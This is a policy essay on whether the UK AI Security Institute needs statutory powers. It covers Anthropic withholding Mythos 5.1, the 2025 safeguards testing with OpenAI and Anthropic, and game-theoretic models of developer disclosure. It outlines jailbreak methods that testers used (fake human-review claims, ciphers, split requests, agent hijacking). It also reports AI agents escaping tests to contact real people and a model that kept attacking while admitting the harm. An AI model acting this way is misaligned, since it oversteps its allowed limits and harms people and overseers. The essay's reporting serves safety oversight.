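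This is possible but unproven. Neither company answered ITPro's request for confirmation. All three models were already on sale when Politico published its story, so the institute would have had to test them before 22 September, and it is not known whether it did. Stan, writing the same day and drawing on the same Politico story, names only Mythos 5.1 as a model Anthropic had held back. It is therefore well established that one model was withheld, but the claim about a second rests on one reporter's reading of Politico's story.

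#### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change. Butcher's summary of the Telegraph story also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could see again, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind ever stopped sharing its models.

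Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. The real gap was probably longer, because the institute had gone without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report.

The reversal also left developers free to share models again, but did not oblige them to. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described access as restored, which suggests that no new interruption had come to light by then, but they judged that the institute could no longer take its privileged access for granted. A British test of a named model released after 11 October would be better evidence that access had resumed. Because the government usually does not name the models it tests, a gap in access could easily go unnoticed.

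### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic has never publicly explained why it left the British testers out. Observers have suggested several reasons, some much better supported by evidence than others.

The evidence is strongest for the American request. Politico's two sources and the British official's confirmation support it, as does Anthropic's launch announcement. The announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was coordinating with the American government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. Anthropic would have had no need to write that if it had simply lost interest in British testing. The request also fits with *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), which in July described an administration that was already dictating which companies could use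 new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Butcher writes that the White House issued its instruction in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. But the model came out on 1 September, so Anthropic must have decided against a pre-release British test by the end of August. Either the request was older than Butcher's account implies, or Anthropic acted on what it expected the White House to want. The official's reference to a standing policy makes an earlier request more plausible. Still, the press reports show that the White House made a request and that Anthropic withheld a model, but they don't quite establish that Anthropic withheld it because of the request.

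Formally, Anthropic made the choice itself. Butcher calls the instruction an order, but Reuters and Stan both describe a request, and OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. According to the Financial Times, British officials saw a company falling into line with the Trump administration. That seems a fair description, and it makes this explanation less different from the first than it appears. The US government had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers only three months earlier, so the company had strong reasons to treat a polite request as more than a request. The only evidence that Anthropic wanted to shut the British out for reasons of its own is the company's silence. The fact that it let the EU's cybersecurity agency begin testing the older Mythos 5 that same month counts mildly against the idea.

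The evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its August findings is circumstantial. Mythos 5.1 launched about four weeks after the *Incident Report*, and Anthropic, whose models took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, was the company that withheld a model. ITPro mentions the two events close together without claiming a connection, and three facts make one less likely. OpenAI also featured in the findings and still submitted its next major model. The institute had been finding serious faults in Anthropic's models since 2024 without losing access. Anthropic also published its own review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests, which would be odd if it were punishing the institute for publishing similar findings.

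A less hostile version of this theory deserves more attention. The institute had just admitted that an agent running on a restricted model spent up to three days approaching real people from inside a British government test before anybody noticed. Anthropic or the White House might reasonably have wanted to see better controls before sending the institute a more capable model. They would have been worried about containment rather than the institute's criticism. But no official or company has given this as a reason, and it remains a guess.

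Commentators have added wider political explanations. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a network of foreign institutes with early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed British regulation of online speech. The Next Web quotes social media posts by both. McBride's argument is consistent with the official's remark about American companies, but the White House is not reported to have cited speech as a reason.

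British enforcement powers cannot be the cause, because Britain had none over frontier developers and none about to take effect. In July Narayan, the minister, had said only that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach. Narayan was firmer on 12 October, the day after news of the reversal, saying in a speech at Imperial College London that "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). According to Butcher, the amendments expected at that point would have tightened the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical national infrastructure. They would not have given UK AISI a right to see any models.

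## The case for keeping the institutes without powers

People who oppose giving the AI institutes enforcement powers argue that developers tell a body more when it cannot punish them. British ministers, institute staff and developers have praised voluntary cooperation, but very few of them have said outright that powers would damage it.

The clearest statement of this case is in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper on the AI bill the British government was then drafting. The paper warns that turning UK AISI into a regulator would "threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body". It calls for Parliament to make the institute an independent body in law, with limited political control, so that the institute can keep working productively with industry. It compares the institute to NIST and Britain's National Physical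 Laboratory, which have no regulatory powers and owe their standing to technical skill.

One of the six, Keegan McBride, had made a similar point about the United States three weeks earlier. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity*, McBride (2024) warned that new proposals on AI could entangle NIST in politically charged decisions and make people doubt its neutrality. The joint paper cites this essay, so the two count as one argument.

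That argument is a prediction, and the joint paper gives no example of a company that told a testing body less after the body gained powers. The paper supports legislation to impose binding duties on risk management and reporting, and notes that companies often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. Under its proposal, existing regulators, or ministers for a time, would enforce these duties using evidence from UK AISI. The paper doesn't explain why developers would keep confiding in testers whose evidence could lead to a fine.

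They also argued that Britain's bargaining power is limited. Most advanced AI is developed outside Britain, so a British order to delay a model would do little for safety elsewhere. A British demand for very deep access might also encourage other governments to demand the same.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that developers raised this second worry in 2023, after British officials asked for the weights of the leading models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained system, and they are a company's most valuable property. The companies refused, partly because other governments, democratic or not, could then ask too. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that making it had been a mistake. They concluded that it was far better to keep the companies friendly than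 to antagonise them and risk losing access.

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," but added that such a relationship is hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. His remarks give the case limited support, because he was describing what an institute without powers has to do and didn't claim that powers would make developers less open.

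Developers have not made that claim prominently either. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* even calls for federal legislation that would strengthen CAISI and have the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems. The Federation of American Scientists mentioned NIST's lack of regulatory authority while fully supporting the American institute, which suggests that it saw the lack as an advantage. The case therefore depends more on what developers have shared with institutes that had no powers than on what its supporters have said.

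### The safeguards work of 2025

The best evidence comes from work OpenAI and Anthropic did with both institutes in 2025. The companies gave the testers much more than the ability to query a model, and then fixed many of the faults the testers found.

In May 2025 UK AISI began trying to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's products. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only versions of its models, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also let them read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards and its system for banning suspicious accounts so that the testers could study one layer of protection at a time.

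The two teams met about once a week through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and the August release of GPT-5. UK AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some concerned product configurations that let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI changed the products, corrected how it enforced its policies, and further trained its classifiers, the models that flag harmful content.

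By the end of testing, UK AISI thought OpenAI's safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find "universal" attacks, which work on many harmful requests, but only with sophisticated techniques. Developing an attack also triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then tested its security by attacking it after release. Its staff found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought them useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI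 fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could use models with every level of protection from none to full. They also had details of the system's design, a record of known vulnerabilities, the precise rules on prohibited requests, and the scores the classifiers gave each attempt. At critical times the teams were in touch every day.

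The testers got past early versions of Anthropic's safeguards by falsely stating that a human had reviewed the exchange. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split them into pieces that looked innocent. Anthropic patched the false-review weakness and improved its detection of disguised and split requests. One universal jailbreak exposed a more basic weakness, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

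These accounts all come from participants, who had good reasons to present the work as a success. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the "in-depth model access" that both companies gave, and NIST also pointed to concrete security improvements. No outsider has checked how much safer the products became. The accounts are still fairly believable, because companies do not usually volunteer that a government tester could have taken over a customer's session.

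The work was also an easy test of candour. OpenAI and Anthropic want safeguards that work, and they could fix many of these faults without delaying a launch. CAISI's most alarming finding concerned a product already on sale. It would be harder for a company to tell the government about a fault that takes three months to fix in a model due out next week. Even without the threat of punishment, the companies kept the training of their top models to themselves, as The New York Times reported in 2026.

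OpenAI also began this work with UK AISI four months after the British government had said it would legislate, so the prospect of a British law evidently did not stop the company from talking to the institute. This counts against the view that any talk of regulation makes developers less candid. But it is only weak evidence of how they would respond to a law that let the testers themselves block a release, since the government was not planning one.

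### Which parts a statute could have demanded

An access power could have secured most of the materials. Parliament could require a developer to hand over a helpful-only version of its model, safeguard prototypes, internal policies and classifier scores, and to switch off account bans during tests. All of these existed, and an official could describe them in a letter.

But the official would first have to know that such materials existed. A law drafted in early 2024 would probably not have mentioned the written reasoning of a monitor model. A broad right to "any relevant information" would cover it, but someone at the institute would still have to think to ask for it. In the 2025 work, the companies' engineers knew which materials would save the testers time and offered them.

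Enforcement powers could also make developers' records less informative. Anthropic gave the testers a record of vulnerabilities it already knew about. A law could require every developer to provide such a record, but a company may write less down if it expects officials to read it. Its engineers could discuss the worst faults in person, leaving no record of them.

OpenAI's custom work would be even harder to require by law, because the company built special configurations for UK AISI in response to what the testers had just found. If a statute required "reasonable assistance", a reluctant company could work through its lawyers and wait until the deadline to provide it. A law could also make engineers attend the weekly meetings, but it couldn't make them suggest better ways to attack their own product.

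A regulator could order a developer to fix a fault, and might well get faster repairs from a company that would otherwise do nothing. It would have more trouble ordering what Anthropic did after the universal jailbreak, when the company decided that a patch was not enough and redesigned the safeguards. Only someone who knows the system well can judge whether a redesign is needed, and an order to "redesign where appropriate" would still leave that decision to the company.

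So a statute could have compelled companies to hand over most of what they did, but little of the help that came with it. That help need not be lost, because an access power does not stop a company from doing more than the law requires, and companies that wanted to help in 2025 would presumably still want to. To show that powers would reduce candour, opponents need to explain why a company would stop volunteering information.

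### How a developer might decide whether to tell

Suppose that shortly before a launch, a developer finds that one of its safeguards sometimes fails. The institute's testers are unlikely to notice, and the company can tell them or keep quiet.

Suppose an AI company finds a fault in its model and is deciding whether to tell an institute without enforcement powers. If it does, the institute's specialists will help fix the fault, which is worth £5 million to the company. Telling the institute also creates risks, such as a leak or an embarrassing paragraph in a public report, with an expected cost of £2 million. The company tells the institute because doing so leaves it £3 million better off.

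Suppose the institute has an approval power. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that officials who hear about the fault will delay the launch, which would cost it £100 million. This risk adds an average of £20 million to the cost of telling the institute, raising it from £2 million to £22 million. The institute's help is still worth only £5 million, so telling would leave the company £17 million worse off than keeping quiet. The company therefore keeps quiet, and the institute loses the chance to help fix the fault.

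Parliament could make concealment an offence. But if officials discover only one concealed fault in ten, the company will expect to pay, on average, only a tenth of the fine. For a £100 million fine, that is £10 million, which is less than the £17 million cost of disclosing the fault. The fine would have to exceed £170 million to make disclosure the cheaper choice again.

The same reasoning can be put in general terms. Let *B* be the value of the institute's help and *C* the cost of exposure. Let *q* be the chance of a delay and *D* its cost, and let *p* be the chance that officials discover a concealment and *F* the fine. The company tells when

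*pF* > *C* + *qD* − *B*.

With these figures, and no fine for concealment, the company stops sharing the information once the chance of delay rises above 3%, because the expected loss from delay (3% of £100 million) then exceeds the £3 million it gains from being open. A regulator could therefore lose the information even if it blocked few launches.

Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If officials discovered half of all concealed faults, a fine of just over £34 million would be enough. Whistleblowers, inspections and the institute's own tests could all raise the chance of discovery.

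Fines on large companies could also reach the necessary size. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed £170 million for any company with a turnover above about £5.7 billion.

The kind of power also matters. Almost all of the added cost in the example comes from the possible delay, which an access power alone would not cause. The example is therefore a serious argument against giving testers an approval power, but a very weak one against giving them a right to see models.

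Real companies are more likely to report faults than the one in the example. Many engineers would report a dangerous fault even if doing so hurt their employer. A fault that comes out after launch can also bring lawsuits and lose customers, so hiding one is usually risky. And a company that needs approval for every new model has a motive, described in *Certified Safe*, to earn the regulator's trust. Aviation and nuclear power, where firms have long had to decide whether to report their own faults, are a better guide to the size of the effect than the example is.

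The example also counts only the company's gains and losses. If the fault could help someone make a weapon, a delay that costs the company £100 million may be well worth it to everyone else. An approval power would let the institute stop a launch that the developer might otherwise go ahead with, but the institute would hear about fewer faults. Which arrangement is safer depends on how often developers act on faults when nobody can make them. The 2025 work is encouraging on this point, though mainly for faults that were cheap to fix.

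### Compulsory disclosure and the incentive to test

Economists make a related argument that companies may run fewer tests if they must disclose the results, because they can't be punished for hiding something they never found out.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite set out one version of this argument in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). In their model, a seller can test its product for free, and buyers cannot see whether it has done so. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers who see no result assume that the seller tested and got a bad one. The seller can't convince them otherwise, so it tests the product and publishes the result. If the law makes sellers publish any result they have, a seller with nothing to publish can credibly say that it never ran the test, so it may choose not to test rather than risk a bad result.

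Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reached a similar conclusion about dangerous products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). They agreed that compulsory disclosure is better for consumers once a company has the information. But a company that is allowed to withhold bad findings has more reason to investigate its products' risks, so voluntary disclosure can leave society better off.

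The example of the failing safeguard shows how this could apply to AI. Suppose the company doesn't yet know about the fault, and an optional £1 million test has a 50% chance of revealing it. Under the voluntary system, finding the fault is worth £3 million to the company, or £1.5 million on average, so it runs the test. Under an approval power with a perfectly enforced duty to report, finding the fault would cost the company £17 million, or £8.5 million on average, on top of the price of the test, so it skips the test. Perfect enforcement of the duty to report makes things worse in this case because even the company doesn't learn about the fault.

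These results hold only if the law requires companies to disclose test results but does not require them to test, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has tested, and the company does not have to pay for all the harm its product causes. Polinsky and Shavell found that the difference between compulsory and voluntary disclosure disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for harm even if it was careful. The company then pays for the harm from a dangerous product whether or not it disclosed the danger.

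The models also describe sellers who disclose results to their customers. A developer that reports to an institute in confidence may not lose sales, so the argument is weaker in that case unless the report can lead to a delay or a penalty. Developers also have commercial reasons to test. They need to know what an AI model can do to sell it, and are unlikely to stop measuring how well it writes software. If they cut anything, it would probably be the optional searches for dangerous behaviour, whose results the institutes most want.

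One reply is that a law can require the tests too, as a 1962 act of Congress did for drugs. A company that has to run a test gains nothing by preferring not to know the result. An AI institute can also run tests itself, and the developer then has no choice about what the government learns.

Requiring tests by law works well for standard ones, such as fixed sets of questions on chemistry or hacking. It works less well for testing like that done by UK AISI and OpenAI in 2025, when each attack grew out of the one before and nobody could have listed them in advance. A company could also run every required test properly and still avoid looking for other problems. A sensible law would therefore combine a list of required tests with time for the institute's own staff to explore the model, though it would still be unclear how much the company's engineers would help them.

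### British plans to legislate, 2024 to 2026

British policy has moved from promising binding rules to defending the voluntary system, though the reasons ministers gave had little to do with keeping developers candid. Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised rules only for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the government would work to make the companies' existing safety commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, a campaign group. These included letting governments test models before release.

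By September 2024 the press was reporting that the planned bill would make the voluntary commitments legally binding and turn UK AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute paper, a response to this plan, supported making commitments binding in principle, but warned that not all of them would translate easily into law and that a rushed bill could harm relations between UK AISI and developers.

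In January 2025, the UK government still intended to legislate on AI, and told a parliamentary committee that it agreed AI needed its own legislation and would shortly consult on binding rules for the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), a summary by a society of technology lawyers, adds that the government would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers.

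That phrase describes a coherent plan, though it may look contradictory. The law would bind developers and secure the institute's existence, while the institute would still work with them by consent. ControlAI cites the government's promise in support of its own proposal to make the institute a regulator with enforcement powers. This overstates the promise, since a body can have a basis in law without having any power over companies. H.R. 9363, an American bill, would give CAISI a legal basis of this kind.

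TIME described a different advantage of legislation that same month. If the law required developers to share information, the institute would have less need to stay on friendly terms with them. Ministers, by contrast, expected a law to support the voluntary relationship. Neither expectation was tested, because the government did not introduce the bill and the plan for compulsory testing lapsed.

By July 2026, when Narayan told Parliament about UK AISI's access, the government was defending the existing arrangements. UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* reports that in August, after AI agents had escaped from several companies' tests, Narayan said the government would consider compulsory testing if existing mechanisms failed. MLex's *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says* reports that the science minister has also said the voluntary approach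 could stay.

This is a reasonable position, and probably the best official version of the case. It keeps an arrangement that has worked, and the threat to legislate if it fails gives developers a reason to keep it working. But the threat is only useful if developers believe it, and ministers never said what would count as failure. The White House request of September 2026 looked like an obvious example of such a failure.

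Narayan nevertheless played down the need for a law while the request was still in force. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported on 8 October that the minister saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, called this an overstatement. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks being sued, but the law does not forbid the training itself.

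Even if the argument were correct, it would be irrelevant. UK AISI mostly tests models built by American companies, and a ban on training such models in Britain would not get them to the institute before release.

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, took the risks more seriously but still did not propose compulsory testing. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that companies were now using AI to build their next models. UK AISI had written to warn that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though this remained highly uncertain. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Budget had also put another £500 million into frontier AI testing,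 cyber defence and the protection of public services, but the institute's legal position stayed the same.

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety by November 2027. Under its principles, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how developers manage risks. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggests that these experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". This might encourage more candour than any list of documents, because someone who works alongside the engineers can hear about problems that nobody has written down. It would also require considerable trust or a legal right of entry.

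Liam Byrne, the Labour MP questioning Burnham, doubted that developers would go along with the principles. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If so, voluntary openness has limits even at a company that has shared a great deal with the institutes.

Asked about a domestic AI bill, Burnham indicated that countries should agree on common principles first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the government had set no timetable for a bill. On 20 November, the government had responded to a parliamentary committee's call for comprehensive AI legislation by stressing the role of existing regulators. In December, the Business Secretary rejected compulsory testing because of the risk of losing access to overseas technology. That reason likewise had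 nothing to do with how much developers tell the testers.

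## The case that access by goodwill is fragile

Supporters of enforcement powers mostly accept that the institutes have done useful work with willing companies. They object that a developer can stop cooperating whenever it likes, and that nobody has to act on what the tests find.

### The calls for legal powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body that researches data and AI, made this argument in *Safety first?* (2024), six months after the Bletchley summit. Its staff had interviewed dozens of people who evaluate AI models or know how other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, check safety.

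They thought the voluntary agreements were already "fraying", because three of the four leading developers had not given UK AISI the early access it asked for. Companies that gave access usually let testers only send prompts to the model, and did not share their training data. Many evaluators also said that current testing suited companies better than the public, since companies have commercial reasons to focus on performance and on faults that could embarrass them.

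The main complaint was that UK AISI could not refuse a release or attach conditions to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to letting a drug company write its own safety standards and sell the drug whatever the results. It concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute." It wanted Parliament to let UK AISI and other regulators demand models, training data and documents, and block releases that looked too dangerous. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that an industry levy might pay for this one.

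That conclusion goes too far. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed many faults in 2025 at the prompting of institutes that could not block anything, so testing without approval powers clearly has some value. The argument also conflicts with the same article's claim that current tests cannot establish whether a model is safe, because a regulator that blocked releases based on those tests would make many mistakes. The Ada Lovelace Institute answered that approval powers would push testing methods to improve, as they have in other industries. That may be right, but the first few decisions would still rest on weak tests.

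By July 2026 the research group had changed its mind about who should hold the powers. It now wanted a dedicated regulator to compel access, set conditions for release and intervene after harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It praised UK AISI's technical ability but thought the institute was cut off from any regulator that could act on its findings.

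Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) after a year-long inquiry with ten evidence sessions. The report is largely about people whom AI systems have already harmed, such as prisoners whom software has profiled unfairly and workers it has wrongly flagged for discipline. The committee complains that British law mostly applies to whoever uses an AI system rather than to those who design it.

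The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that UK AISI has no statutory power and that Britain's other regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block their release. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a government witness had told the committee that the institute "complements the regulatory regimes" by giving a deeper understanding of models. But regulators can't use that understanding to keep a model from being released.

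The committee wants a single AI regulator and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It would also ban very powerful systems that could escape human control (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). This scheme is much wider than a right to test frontier models, and someone could easily support the access power without the rest.

In the United States, former officials have made this argument. Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI advisor at NIST. Their article with Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, responds to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body that would review models for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition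 of selling in America.

They warn that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A body that relies on such access is "free to evaluate only what it is allowed to see", however independent it is in other ways. They propose a contract committing developers to provide both money and access for several years, including access to unreleased models they use internally, so that no developer could quietly withdraw either one. This would be firmer than the present agreements and would need no approval power, though a company could still decline to sign.

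Campaigners in Britain were already pressing for a law when the news about Mythos 5.1 broke in September. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) notes that a bill drafted by ControlAI was due before Parliament that same week. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, had proposed the bill, which would make it illegal to build superintelligent AI in Britain. Ministers would also have to keep watch on systems that might lead to it, and limit them. Later in the autumn, Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reported that the deadline for answering the committee had passed with no commitments, and that campaign groups had written to the prime minister. The withholding of Mythos 5.1 gave campaigners an obvious example, though neither the bill nor the letter was a response to it.

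### Developers choose the model, the date and the depth

In the first days of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model with unusual hacking ability. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability, but did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The institute had no say in which of the two it would test. Whatever Anthropic's reason, this is a documented case of a testing gap that had nothing to do with how dangerous the models were.

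Developers also decide how deep the testing goes. OpenAI supplied a faulty early version of o1 in 2024. Companies still keep the training of their best models to themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which a company submits one version for testing and sells another that behaves differently. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this deliberately, but it could happen by accident, because small changes after a test can alter a model's behaviour.

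A statute could fairly easily settle which model is tested and when. The depth of access would be harder to settle. As eWeek points out, a law would have to specify whether testers get only the model or the whole agent, with its tools, passwords and network access. Under the voluntary system, the testers and the developer can work this out for each test, provided the developer is willing.

### Uncooperative developers get less scrutiny

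A voluntary system examines only the companies that agree to it, and there is no reason to expect the companies outside it to be more careful. Narayan's July 2026 list of developers giving early access to their core models did not include xAI or Meta. Ritchie links Grok, xAI's model, to a scandal earlier that year over "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude pictures of real people.

xAI and Meta may not have refused. Narayan did not say they did, and xAI had signed an agreement with CAISI two months earlier. The institute may not have asked, or may have had access on other terms. Information was also lacking in 2024. That year a committee of MPs worried that UK AISI might struggle to get unreleased models without powers of compulsion, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Computer Weekly then asked the responsible department whether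 it had tested all the models that companies had promised, and received no answer.

Open-weight models are a partial exception, because the AI Security Institute can download them like anyone else. It has tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, and it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months before them. A developer that publishes its weights can still avoid scrutiny before release, though, and early scrutiny matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall the files afterward.

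### Does dependence soften the findings?

An institute that needs access to a company's next model has a reason to criticize the last one less harshly. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar conflict of interest at credit-rating agencies, which collected fees from the firms whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The government funds UK AISI, but the institute depends on developers for access to their models, which it needs just as much as money.

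For now this is conjecture, and most of the evidence is against it. In August 2026 the institute published its report on the agents that had approached real people during its tests, and named the models. On 23 October, 12 days after the news that American developers could share models with it again, it went further and published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which found that Anthropic's model often kept attacking even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The institute would probably not have published that finding if it were trying to please Anthropic.

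There are weaker signs on the other side. The institute's director reacted mildly to losing access to Mythos 5.1, and ministers have refused to name the companies that do not cooperate. Ritchie also notes that the institute's evaluation of the first Mythos covered its increased capabilities as much as its risks. A government report that a model can carry out a long cyberattack is a warning, but it is also fairly good advertising to customers who want a powerful model.

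If testers softened their reports, outsiders would find it difficult to detect, because they cannot read what was left out. Fear of losing access could influence testers even if no company made a threat. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic never linked its decision to withhold the model to the institute's findings, but a cautious official might still wonder whether they played a part. A legal right to the next model would remove that worry, which is probably the best reason to think an access power could make an institute more honest in public.

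### Nobody has to act on a bad result

Ritchie calls UK AISI a fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and exits. The institute can warn ministers of a coming risk and advise a developer to reduce it, but neither the institute nor the ministers can force the developer to act. UK AISI had examined the first Mythos model when Anthropic chose which companies would get it, but the British government had no formal influence over that choice.

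In 2024, for example, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet after the US and UK AI safety institutes had got past its safeguards in a joint test. Delaying the release would have achieved little, since rival models had the same weakness, but the decision was Anthropic's alone.

By contrast, *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says that UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. OpenAI's own account, however, concedes that skilled testers could still get past the repaired safeguards.

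There is no public case of a developer ignoring a grave warning from either institute and causing serious harm as a result. Developers have no obligation to cooperate, but it is still only a prediction that one would someday exploit this. The prediction is reasonable, because the faults companies have fixed so far were mostly cheap to fix, and they will have much more reason to refuse when a fix is expensive.

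### Cooperation under the threat of law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), by the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, gives one reason companies might volunteer for something that costs them money. It models a regulator bargaining with a polluting firm. The regulator can offer the firm a subsidy or threaten it with legislation. A threatened firm may agree to cut pollution because a law would cost it more.

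Suppose that voluntary testing costs an AI developer £4 million a year and a legal mandate would cost it £20 million. Parliament may pass the mandate, but only if the developer refuses voluntary testing. If the chance of that is 50%, refusing costs £10 million on average, so the developer cooperates. If the chance is 10%, refusing costs only £2 million on average, so it does better to refuse. The two options cost the same when the chance is 20%, because 20% of £20 million is £4 million.

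The threat also limits how much an institute can ask for. At a 50% chance of legislation, the developer would accept voluntary testing that cost up to £10 million. At 25%, the limit falls to £5 million, so the testers might get the model for only a week, with no help from its engineers. Segerson and Miceli found that the quality of an agreement depends on the strength of the threat and on which side has more bargaining power. A weak threat can produce an agreement that does much less than the law would have.

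The example assumes that cooperating removes the threat completely. More generally, let *V* be the cost of voluntary testing and *M* the cost of the mandate. Let *r* be the chance of a mandate if the developer refuses, and *s* the chance if it cooperates. The developer cooperates when

(*r* − *s*)*M* > *V*.

With the figures above, cooperation is worthwhile for a company only if it lowers the chance of a law by more than 20 percentage points. If a government is certain to legislate however well companies behave, they don't have this reason to cooperate in the meantime.

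The threat of a mandate is weaker when there are several developers. Suppose there are five, and any one of them would raise the chance of a mandate by 10 percentage points if it dropped out. Dropping out saves that company £4 million, and the added risk of a mandate costs it £2 million, so it leaves. The added risk also costs the other four £2 million each, bringing the industry's total loss to £10 million, but the company that left bears only its own share. This could explain why some developers are slow to join even when the industry as a whole wants to avoid regulation.

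#### When the threat fades

If the threat of law were the main reason for cooperation, British access should have got worse in late 2025, when that threat seemed to recede. On 8 July 2025, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered a question about compulsory testing by promising AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament. Asked two days later whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, Clark replied on 18 July that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By the end of October, Narayan was answering a question about compulsory testing by pointing to the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. According to another UK Parliament transcript, a witness told the human rights committee that month that, if rumours were right, the consultation on the AI bill had slipped into the new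 year.

Developers gave UK AISI its best access so far in the first half of 2026. The threat of a British law can't have kept them cooperating. American or European rules may have worried them more, but a simpler explanation is that they wanted the institute's help. If that help is worth £5 million to a developer and testing costs £4 million, the developer gains from taking part even if no law is expected.

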